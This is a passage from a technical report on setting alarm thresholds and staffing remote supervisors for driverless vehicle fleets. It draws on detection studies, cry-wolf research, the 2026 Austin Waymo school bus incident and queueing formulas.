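In the fleet example, a threshold of 2.5 produces false alarms on 0.62% of judgements, or 0.37 an hour per vehicle and 373 an hour across the fleet. If a trip lasts 20 minutes and the judgements are independent, about 12% of trips contain at least one false alarm. If the software judged once a second with the same false-alarm rate per judgement, the fleet's total would rise to about 22,000 an hour.

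Real systems usually produce fewer alarms than such a multiplication suggests, because wrong judgements come in runs and the system counts each run as one alarm. Xu and Sankar's software makes a judgement every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour. A limit of 2% would allow 720 wrong judgements an hour, but the software produced false alarms at a rate of 107 an hour. Limits of 1% and 5% led to 58 and 262 an hour. These rates are imprecise because the recordings without an approaching car lasted only six minutes in total. The rate of 107 is based on 11 alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 214.

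Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, show how much two window-based rates can differ. They collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking back control from driver assistance, which steers or controls speed while the driver stays responsible. In one part of the study, they tested whether a model could predict takeovers from the way a car closes in on the vehicle ahead. They used 308 takeovers and 1,268 comparison windows in which the assistance stayed on. Each window lasted up to three seconds, and the model made a prediction every quarter of a second.

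The researchers aimed for false alarms in 5% of the quarter-second intervals and measured 5.3%. The false-alarm rate per window was higher, at 10.0%, because each window contains up to 12 intervals and any of them can raise a false alarm. If the errors had been independent, a full window would have had a 48% chance of containing at least one. The actual rate was much lower because errors clustered in the same windows.

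The researchers also set thresholds by window, which gives three points on one ROC curve.

| False alarms, share of windows | Takeovers detected | Detected at least 1 second early |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33% | 20% |
| 5.3% | 48% | 29% |
| 11.6% | 58% | 38% |

If the bell-curve model holds, these points correspond to a d′ between 1.4 and 1.6, about half the value in the fleet example. With a d′ of 1.57 and a miss counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the fleet would produce about 730 false alarms an hour and still miss 4.5 of the 6 events.

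These percentages can't be converted into false alarms per driving hour, because the researchers chose the comparison windows from moments when a car was closing in on another and did not count how often such moments occur. The choice of windows also makes the predictive value look high, because takeovers made up a fifth of the sample. At the 5.3% setting, 148 of 215 alarms (69%) preceded a takeover. If a takeover followed only 1% of such moments on the road, that figure would be about 8% at the same threshold.

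### Events caught at a fixed number of false alarms

A more useful test fixes the number of false alarms per driving hour and counts the events the detector catches. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, did this for drivers switching assistance on and for drivers taking back control. BATON is a set of recordings from ordinary trips, with video of the road and driver and signals from the car. The tests used 162 hours from 150 drivers, with 1,800 switches to assistance and 1,793 takeovers. The models used five seconds of data to predict whether the driver would make a change in the next three seconds. The researchers tested them on 20 drivers whose recordings were not used in training.

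The table shows the share of events caught by the model with the highest result at one false alarm per hour.

| Event | 0.5 false alarms per hour | 1 per hour | 2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches assistance on | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Driver takes over, model sees pedals and steering | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| Driver takes over, model sees only what came earlier | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Quadrupling the permitted false alarms raised the share of takeovers the model caught by about three percentage points. The model had already caught the easy cases, and lowering the threshold added mostly false alarms. At one false alarm an hour, it caught 24% of takeovers at least two seconds in advance.

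Even the 28% overstates how well the model predicted takeovers. A driver who takes over usually starts by braking or turning the wheel, and the model's input included those movements from before the assistance switched off. For the last row of the table, the researchers removed the pedal and steering signals and ended the data at least one second before the driver acted. The best model then caught 2 of 92 takeovers. Larger models and up to a minute of earlier data barely improved the ranking of risky moments, so the recordings probably contain little advance warning of what a driver will do.

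Wang and Zhou's study and BATON share authors and recording equipment, but not data. Both predict when drivers take over or hand over control, not when a driverless vehicle needs help. Many drivers take over to turn off a road or because they feel like driving, and no one could predict that from a road-facing camera. A driverless vehicle can also use information from its planning software, which may show that it has found no safe path. Its alarms could therefore be far better than these results suggest, but operators have not published the figures needed to check.

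False alarms also add up across a fleet. A driver may tolerate one per hour, but at the same rate per vehicle, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would send its supervisors 1,000 false alarms per hour.

### When an alarm costs more than it saves

The cost rule gives the best threshold for a given detector, but even at that threshold, an alarm may be hardly better than none. A break-even rate tests whether an alarm is worth having at a particular setting. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated one for simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects. When an alarm sounds, the arm stops, the scene resets and the arm starts again. This saves time if the attempt was failing, but wastes a reset and another attempt if it would have succeeded.

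Their formula for the highest affordable false-alarm rate can be written as:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × h × S / X

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, h is the share of failures that the alarm catches, S is the saving from each failure caught, and X is the extra loss from each false alarm. The researchers measured losses in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset.

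One alarm sounded when the arm had not moved more than a centimetre for some time. With the first of two control models, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the alarm caught 88% of the failures. It sounded on average at step 133 of 220, so each catch saved 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. Each false alarm lost the equivalent of 1.24 resets, so the alarm would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The researchers had chosen a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. With the second model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. With both models, responding to the alarm therefore lost more than it saved, and ignoring it would have been better.

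Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would have been only 2.0–3.3%. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of alarm and response produced no alarms on new attempts.

The result depends heavily on how bad a miss is. Every failure in the simulation was an attempt that ran out of time, so a miss wasted only the rest of the attempt and caused no damage or injury. For the fleet of 1,000 vehicles, where a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the same reasoning gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 7.7% at a threshold of 2.27. The actual rate is 1.2%, so the alarm is well worth having. If a miss were only as bad as 100 false alarms, the break-even rate would be 0.77%, and the fleet would do better with no alarm than with one set at that threshold.

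The failure rate also matters. When the researchers weakened a control model until 34% of its attempts failed, a different type of alarm did reduce costs. The response to an alarm matters too. Having the arm release the object, back off and try again, instead of resetting, cut the losses caused by the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but produced no clear gain with the two main models.

A fleet operator has a similar choice, because a vehicle can either keep driving while its request is open or stop first. A false alarm that stops a vehicle delays its passengers and the traffic behind it, so it is more disruptive than one that a supervisor can dismiss while the vehicle keeps driving. An operator that makes its requests less disruptive can tolerate a lower threshold with the same detector.

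### Where the cost rule runs into difficulty

The rule treats how much worse a miss is than a false alarm as a known number, but people can reasonably disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. With d′ = 3, each tenfold change in this number moves the best threshold by 0.77. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 3.04, and the fleet has about 72 false alarms and 3.1 misses an hour. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the best threshold is 1.5, and the fleet has about 4,000 false alarms and 0.4 misses an hour.

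If a false alarm takes a supervisor 30 seconds, 1,000 of them take a little over eight hours. That much work may be reasonable to prevent a robotaxi from blocking a quiet street for a while, but preventing one from hitting a pedestrian would justify far more. The company pays for the supervisors, while other road users bear much of the harm from a miss, so a company that counts only its own costs will choose a higher threshold than the public would want.

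Setting a separate threshold for each class of alarm removes some of the disagreement. A single threshold would treat missing a dirty cabin as seriously as missing an unconscious passenger. Some designers avoid deciding how to weigh a miss against a false alarm by fixing the number of false alarms and catching as many events as they can within that limit, as Kang and Seo did with ten false alarms an hour. This limit is easier to agree on and to check, but it still implies a weight for each miss, which changes whenever the base rate does.

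The base rate varies with place and weather. Suppose a snowstorm makes vehicles need help ten times as often, so the fleet has 60 real events an hour. At the old threshold of 2.27, misses rise from 1.4 to 14 an hour. The rule would lower the threshold to 1.5, which reduces misses to 4 but raises false alarms from 700 to about 4,000.

Snow would probably make the detector worse as well, so the d′ measured in good weather would no longer apply. When Xu and Sankar moved from a stationary car to a moving one, whose own noise masked the sounds, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.56 and the share of approaches detected at their 2% setting fell from 88% to 29%. Changing the location had a more mixed effect. When they set the threshold at four junctions and used it at a fifth, detection hardly changed, as long as the part of the software that recognises vehicle sounds had been trained on all five. When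 they also left the fifth junction out of that training, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour.

Operators can keep false alarms near a target rate by measuring them at each site and adjusting the threshold there. Kang and Seo set each site's threshold from two minutes of normal driving. Their target was 10 false alarms an hour, and the actual rates were between 7 and 13. This method can't measure how many events the system misses, because normal driving contains no events to detect.

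The rule also assumes that every false alarm wastes the same amount of time. Each one takes 30 seconds of a supervisor's work, but if other requests are waiting, it also delays every request behind it, including the real ones. The time lost therefore depends on the number of alarms and so on the threshold, which the rule is supposed to calculate from the time lost.

In the snowstorm, the higher base rate favors a lower threshold, but the longer queue favors a higher one. At 30 seconds per alarm, a threshold of 1.5 would keep 34 supervisors constantly busy, compared with 6 in ordinary weather. A team of ten can answer at most 1,200 alarms an hour, so it would need a threshold of about 2.07 in the storm. At that threshold, the fleet would miss between 10 and 11 events an hour instead of 4, and the supervisors would have no spare time for a sudden burst of requests.

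## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

The threshold calculation assumes that a supervisor studies every alarm with equal care. In the example fleet of 1,000 vehicles, only 1 alarm in 153 is real at the best threshold. When so few alarms are real, people may start to ignore them or respond late, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The evidence comes mostly from students doing simulated control tasks and from a few studies of air traffic controllers, so applying it to robotaxi supervisors requires some inference.

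In most experiments people can ignore an alarm, but a fleet sends each request to a supervisor who has to reply. A supervisor who no longer trusts the alarms may therefore give a hasty "all clear", which can be worse than no answer.

### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. Joachim Meyer, then at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

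In principle, false alarms and misses should affect people differently. False alarms lower the share of alarms that are real, so many of them should make people slow to respond. Misses make silence a less reliable sign that all is well, so many of them should make people keep checking for themselves, at the expense of their other work. In the example fleet, silence is wrong only about once in 43,000 judgements, so a rational supervisor would trust it and doubt the alarms.

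Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance (acting on an alert) is independent of reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert). They asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for readings outside a safe range. One group had no help, and the other three each had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it classified a reading as unsafe. One aid was always right. The other two were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One of these made only false alarms and the other made only misses, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

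| Aid | Failures signalled | False alarms | Average response time to a failure | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

As predicted, students with the miss-prone aid responded quickly when it sounded but watched the gauge themselves the rest of the time, and their tracking suffered. They responded to the alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Their tracking error averaged 182, compared with 98 to 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid.

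False alarms had more effects than the theory predicts. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alert and accepted 35% of false alerts. They also tracked poorly before any alert sounded, with an average error of 243. The aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent.

The researchers concluded that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance. However, they also consider that students may have been reading the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, which would make the effect on reliance look less like distrust. The aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so preparing was sensible even for someone who fully trusted its silence.

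Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested aids that both missed threats and gave false alarms. Sixty students decided whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. Before each image they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and after each answer they learned whether it was correct, which made misses as visible as false alarms. Less accurate green cues did not change how students responded to red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were right.

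Both experiments showed that false alarms can reduce people's trust in the system's silence, while misses do not reduce their trust in its alarms. Other results are consistent with full independence, where false alarms affect only trust in alarms and misses affect only trust in silence. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) lists studies supporting each view.

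The dispute matters less for a fleet whose staff only respond to vehicles' requests than it would in a control room. Waymo's supervisors do not watch vehicles between requests, so they have to assume that a vehicle is fine unless it sends one. Any harm from false alarms would therefore come through compliance, meaning how they respond to requests. In an operation where staff also watch the fleet, distrust of the alarms could lead them to watch the camera feeds at the expense of requests.

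### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, answering roughly three-quarters of alarms when three-quarters were real. The rest answered all of them or none.

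Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are real, is a poor strategy if people cannot tell which alarms are real. When 75% are real, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. At the example fleet's rates, a supervisor who took a random 1 in 153 alarms seriously would catch about one real event every 33 hours, although the alarms flagged more than four real events an hour. This estimate extrapolates far below the 25% rate of real alarms that Bliss and colleagues tested.

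In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students supervised a simulated process in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were real, and they could not check whether an alarm was real. When 50% or fewer were real, most students left a significant number of alarms unanswered. In the second experiment, students could look at the underlying data before deciding whether to respond, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller.

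People can also respond too much. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students judged displays from a simulated production plant with help from a warning light. Some of the warnings carried no information, but the students adjusted to this only partly and were still responding to those warnings at the end.

The main field study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), found no cry-wolf effect. It examined radar tracks from five air traffic control facilities around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Where the false-alert rate was higher, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond late, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

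Several things could explain why the field study conflicts with the laboratory results. Controllers can check an alert against the radar, much as the students in Manzey's second experiment could check theirs. They are also trained professionals with lives at stake. Their alerts were true more often than many in the laboratory, at 53%. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier work by Getty and others in which people responded promptly when 39% of alerts were true and slowed down only at 25%. The field study could also have missed a modest effect because it compared only five facilities.

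Nuisance alerts were much more common in other air traffic data. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisances. Their estimate depends partly on whether controllers responded, so it cannot show whether controllers were ignoring alerts they should have acted on. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief, so its results have the same ambiguity.

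At a West African centre, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). This false-alarm rate is close to the example fleet's and far outside the range in which Wickens and colleagues found no harm.

Like an air traffic controller, a robotaxi supervisor can look at the scene, so laboratory results from tasks with no evidence to check are probably too pessimistic. But a controller has followed the same aircraft for some minutes and may have already spotted the conflict, while a supervisor often first sees the street when the request opens, so the field study is weak reassurance for fleets.

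### The 70% figure

Designers often cite a rule that an automated aid stops helping once it is right less than about 70% of the time. The rule comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63–77%).

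Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration. They selected studies more strictly and used a better measure, the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they got a similar crossing point of 65%, but the interval widened to 39–72%. Only two of the studies, one of them the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, contained any case in which an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. The other ten studies gave no crossing point.

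Even a precise figure would not help a fleet much, because reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct decisions to stay silent. In the example fleet, an alarm that never sounded would be correct 99.99% of the time. At a threshold of 2.27, the fleet's alarm is correct in 98.8% of its judgements, but 152 of every 153 alarms are false.

Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software exceeded the 65% threshold when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no alert, but fell short when they left those pairs out. They also looked for a link between predictive value and benefit, because such a link would have been more useful to operators, but found no reliable one.

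### Alarm and supervisor as one system with two thresholds

In 1985, Robert Sorkin and David Woods proposed analysing an alarm and the person who monitors it as a single detection system. The software has a threshold for raising an alarm and the person has a threshold for believing it, so help arrives only if the evidence passes both.

The supervisor's threshold follows the same rule as the software's, except that the base rate is now the alarm's predictive value. Suppose a supervisor who looks at the scene can separate real from false alarms with a d′ of 3, and makes errors that are independent of the software's. In the example fleet, the odds against an alarm being real are 152 to 1. If the supervisor treats a missed problem as 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, the best threshold is 0.87. At that threshold, the supervisor recognises 98% of the real alarms and wrongly accepts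 19% of the false ones.

If the supervisor treats the two errors as equally bad, the best threshold rises to about 3.2, and the supervisor dismisses 57% of the real alarms. The fleet would then catch about 2 of its 6 events an hour instead of 4.5. Even an alert, careful supervisor would miss these events, because real alarms are so rare that this threshold produces the fewest total mistakes. The supervisor's error is to give too little weight to missing a real alarm. A company that grades its supervisors on the share of correct answers would encourage this behaviour.

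The two thresholds also affect each other. Raising the software's threshold from 2.27 to 2.5 cuts false alarms from 700 to 373 an hour, but also cuts the real events it flags from 4.61 to 4.15. If this raises the share of real alarms that supervisors recognise from 75% to 90%, the fleet catches 3.7 events an hour instead of 3.5. The higher threshold catches more events whenever it raises that share by more than about 11% in relative terms. An operator could measure recognition at each setting by inserting recorded events with known answers into the queue.

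The most generous of these assumptions is that the supervisor's errors are independent of the software's. A supervisor who looks through the same dirty camera as the software will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second look adds less. Adding a person can even make the result worse. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students with the better cues were right at most about 88% of the time when they combined the cues with their own view of the image, but would have been right about 92% of the time by copying the cues.

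### What happens when people review every alert

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three layers of software that look for attacks on a network. Together the layers flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. In the model, the system acts automatically on some alerts and sends the rest to human analysts, who confirm 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms.

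| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review almost eliminates false alarms, but it also lowers detection, because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they see. The researchers calculated these results from accuracy values they assumed, for illustration, for the software and the analysts. They did not observe a security centre.

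Their equations do not support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Needless actions and missed attacks both change linearly with the share reviewed, so the trade-off between them is the same at every level of review. If 2% of events are attacks, as the model assumes, moving from 12% to full review in 10,000 events prevents about 1,170 needless actions and lets through 17 more attacks, or about 68 needless actions prevented per additional missed attack. Leaving aside the analysts' wages, the least possible review is best if a missed attack is worse than 68 needless actions, and full review is best if it is less bad.

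A mixed policy makes sense when people review selected alerts rather than a random share, but the model doesn't include this kind of selection. The model also assumes that automatic action always works and that analysts stay equally accurate however many alerts they handle. If their accuracy falls as volume rises, or as they lose skill because automation takes over their work, full review looks worse than it does in the table.

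The person's role is the part of the model that applies to vehicles. In the model, the system protects itself unless an analyst cancels the protection, so an analyst can only reduce detection. Similarly, a robotaxi that has stopped for a possible school bus is already doing the safe thing, and the supervisor can only keep it stopped or let it drive on.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street is undivided, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo vehicle approaching from the opposite direction was the first to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal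 agency that investigates transport accidents.

Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past, and a supervisor in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. No one was hurt. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

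The software correctly detected the possible bus, stopped the vehicle and asked a supervisor, but the supervisor's wrong answer made these steps ineffective. NTSB has not published the reason for the answer or described what the supervisor could see.

The wording of the prompt may still have made an error more likely. It combines two questions, whether the object is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A supervisor could answer "no" because they see no bus, or because they see a bus with no lamp lit at that moment. Either way, the vehicle receives the same answer and has permission to go. Four cars driving past the bus may also have suggested that the road was open.

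A wrong "no" is the dangerous error, so if a vehicle simply obeys the answer, its safety at that moment depends on whether one person has judged the scene correctly.

A vehicle could instead treat the supervisor's answer as one more piece of evidence. Suppose its software estimates a 95% chance that a bus with active signals is present, and supervisors answer wrongly 1% of the time whether or not there is one. In 10,000 such scenes, 9,500 have an active bus, and supervisors wrongly answer "no" in 95 of them. They correctly answer "no" in 495 of the other 500. A "no" is therefore wrong in 95 of 590 cases, or 16%, which is far too often for the vehicle to proceed on that answer. If supervisors are wrong 5% of the time, half of the "no" answers are wrong. Waymo's software can reject advice that conflicts with the scene, but it did not do so on East Oltorf Street. The software's confidence about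 the bus is not public.

The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report would probably come in early 2027. In September 2026, the agency's account of the case was still marked preliminary and gave no cause or recommendations. The agency has also begun looking into another Waymo vehicle that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, Audacy reported.

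Most public discussion of these school bus incidents concerns the software. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update it. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains that the agency is examining whether the recall worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the update was in place. Better recognition of buses would reduce the number of prompts, but it would not help when a vehicle recognises a bus, still sends a prompt and gets the wrong answer.

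### Showing the evidence

Giving people a way to check an alarm has the best experimental support of the available remedies. Manzey and colleagues found that being able to check sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. The result changed when students had a second task to do at the same time, so an operator should test any new display with as many requests as come in on a busy evening.

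The evidence also has to be easy to read. The students in the joystick experiment could always see the gauge, but reading it took mental arithmetic. They took about four times as long to respond to genuine alerts as students with a perfect aid, and still accepted a third of the false ones.

For a possible school bus, the display could show an enlarged view of the lights and stop arms next to the question. This should be a clip of several seconds, because a still image may catch a flashing lamp while it is dark. The answer choices could also describe what the supervisor sees, such as "lights off and arms folded", "lights on or arms out" and "cannot tell". The system would release the vehicle only on the first answer, so a supervisor who is unsure could say so and keep the vehicle in place.

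### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely it is to be real, for example with separate colours for "possible" and "probable". People adjust their responses to the share of alarms that are real, so grading lets them respond to each grade according to its own share instead of distrusting all alarms equally.

In the example fleet, an operator could keep the alarm threshold at 2.27 and mark alarms that score above 3.5 as probable and the rest as possible. Each hour there would be about 16 probable alarms, 1.85 of them real, and about 690 possible alarms, 2.76 of them real. About 12% of probable alarms would be real, compared with 0.65% of all alarms taken together, so a probable alarm deserves an immediate look.

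Lower-grade alarms become less credible than before, since only 1 in 250 is real, but they include 60% of the real events that the software flags. If supervisors learn to ignore them, the effect is the same as raising the fleet's threshold to 3.5. Grading is therefore safest where something else limits the harm from an ignored lower-grade alarm, for example where the vehicle stays stopped until someone answers.

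Likelihood also has to stay separate from urgency and harm, because a 5% chance of an unconscious passenger should outrank a 90% chance of a dirty seat. A likelihood grade would probably not have helped in Austin unless the vehicle had also checked the answer against its own confidence.

### A second opinion before release

Under the register of vehicle alarms, a second supervisor must confirm any "no" about a possible school bus. In the example of 10,000 scenes, the second supervisor would review the first's 590 "no" answers. If the two make mistakes independently, wrong releases fall from 95 to about 1. The number of vehicles held unnecessarily rises from 5 to 10.

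Two people who look at the same unclear clip will often make the same mistake. If the second supervisor repeats 30% of the first one's errors, about 29 wrong releases remain. The second supervisor should therefore not see the first one's answer, and should get a fresh clip, or another camera angle if the vehicle has one.

The second check adds little work in this example, 590 checks for 10,000 requests, because most of the scenes contain a real bus. For blocked lanes, most answers let the vehicle move, so a second check on every release would nearly double the work. The delay matters little at a school bus because, if the bus is real, the vehicle has to wait anyway and may detect the stop arms folding before the second supervisor answers.

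## Staffing for ordinary load and for alarm floods

Lower thresholds and second opinions both give supervisors more to do, so an operator has to work out how many supervisors it needs. On an ordinary day, vehicles send alarms more or less independently, and queueing theory gives a good estimate. But a blackout or storm can make hundreds of vehicles send alarms at once, and the estimate can then be badly wrong.

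### Offered load and waiting time

The offered load is the alarm rate multiplied by the average handling time. It equals the average number of supervisors who would be busy if no alarm had to wait. At a threshold of 2.5, the example fleet of 1,000 vehicles raises about 377 alarms an hour. If each takes 30 seconds to handle, the load is 377 × 30 / 3,600, or about 3.14.

Three supervisors can answer only 360 alarms an hour, so their queue would keep growing. Four can keep up on average, but alarms arrive unevenly. Several may come within a few seconds, followed by two quiet minutes, and supervisors cannot use the quiet time to answer alarms that have not yet arrived.

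The Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang derived for telephone exchanges in 1917, gives the resulting waits. If a is the offered load, c the number of supervisors and h the average handling time, then:

- W = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)
- chance that a request has to wait = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + W)
- mean wait = chance of waiting × h / (c − a)

| Supervisors | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
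|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 57% | 20 seconds | 24% |
| 5 | 63% | 27% | 4.4 seconds | 4% |
| 6 | 52% | 12% | 1.2 seconds | 0.7% |

The mean wait includes requests that someone answers at once, and it excludes the 30 seconds of handling. A request that waits 30 seconds is therefore answered after about a minute, the lower end of the time that the register of alarms allows for a blocked lane. With four supervisors, almost a quarter of requests would take longer than that. Adding a fifth supervisor removes most of the delay, and a sixth shortens the mean wait by only another three seconds.

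The formula also gives the number of supervisors needed at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.27 raises the load to about 5.9. The fleet would then need eight supervisors instead of five to keep the mean wait under five seconds, and would catch about one more real event every two hours.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that most take little time and a few take much longer, that any supervisor can take any request, and that vehicles never withdraw requests. The last two assumptions don't hold at Waymo. Vehicles there withdraw many requests, which shortens the queue, but supervisors are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for, which splits the staff into smaller groups and lengthens the queue.

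Alarms wait longer when supervisors are split into small groups, because one group can be overloaded while another is idle. Four separate fleets like the one in the example would need 20 supervisors in total for a mean wait of 4.4 seconds. If the fleets shared one team, 16 supervisors could cut the mean wait to 2.4 seconds.

### The older fan-out rule

In the early 2000s, roboticists asked how many robots one person can control, and called this number fan-out (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021, *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*). The simplest rule divides the time a robot can work alone by the time it then needs from a person.

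Each vehicle in the example fleet raises an alarm about every 9,550 seconds and needs 30 seconds of attention, so the fan-out is 318. Dividing 1,000 vehicles by 318 gives 3.14 supervisors, which equals the offered load. The rule therefore describes a supervisor who is never idle and vehicles whose alarms are perfectly spaced. If an operator staffed to this limit, its queue would grow without end.

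With five supervisors, the same fleet has 200 vehicles per person. If four such fleets share a team of 16, the ratio rises to 250, although each vehicle needs help as often as before. This pooling effect could account for part of the improvement in ratios that companies report as their fleets grow.

### When a vehicle cannot wait

A vehicle stopped for a blocked lane can wait a few seconds, but one joining a freeway cannot. In a 2021 paper, Cathy Wu's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a mathematical model of a ring road with ramps to study how many remote supervisors such merges would require. The main result was that driverless vehicles can greatly reduce the need for supervision by helping each other merge, and that the number of supervisors per vehicle then falls as more of the traffic becomes driverless.

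Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) tested the idea on reconstructed traffic in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. They took sensor counts from the interstates of Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties in California for Wednesday 1 August 2018, and used a traffic simulator to turn the counts into individual vehicles. They made 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles driverless and tracked all the vehicles second by second through 1,097 merge points.

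Their rule for calling a supervisor uses only speed and distance. A vehicle with speed v and maximum acceleration a can travel at most vh + ½ah² in the next h seconds, and the researchers set h at five. If both the merging vehicle and any vehicle in the lane it is joining could reach the merge point within that time, a supervisor takes charge until the merge is over. If the lane is empty, the vehicle merges without a supervisor. A car at 65 mph that can accelerate by 1 metre per second squared could cover about 158 metres in five seconds, so the supervisor takes over well before a collision is likely.

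The researchers compared three kinds of driverless vehicle. Unconnected vehicles share no information. Connected vehicles send each other their planned movements, so the rule no longer has to allow for every movement they could make. Cooperative vehicles also change lanes, when there is space, to let another driverless vehicle in. The table gives the peak number of supervisors needed during the day in Los Angeles County.

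| Driverless share of traffic | Unconnected | Connected | Cooperative | One person per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 29 | 25 | 5,067 |
| 50% | 48 | 41 | 36 | 10,181 |
| 75% | 67 | 49 | 38 | 15,329 |

In all three counties, cooperative vehicles needed over 99% fewer supervisors than the arrangement with one person per vehicle. Much of that reduction comes from not supervising vehicles between merges. Supervising every merge, even onto an empty road, would have taken 38 people in Los Angeles with 25% of traffic driverless. Cooperation reduced the peak number of supervisors by up to 43% compared with unconnected vehicles, and lowered average traffic speed by 3% at most. But in San Bernardino County, with half the traffic driverless, cooperative vehicles needed more supervisors (33) than vehicles that were connected but did not cooperate (27).

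These peaks are known only in hindsight, so the researchers also calculated how large a team would have to be in the long run. They used another of Erlang's formulas, which assumes that a request gets no help if every supervisor is busy. In the example fleet, five supervisors are enough if vehicles can wait 4.4 seconds on average. The same load would require 15 supervisors if no vehicle could wait and only one request in a million were allowed to find everyone busy.

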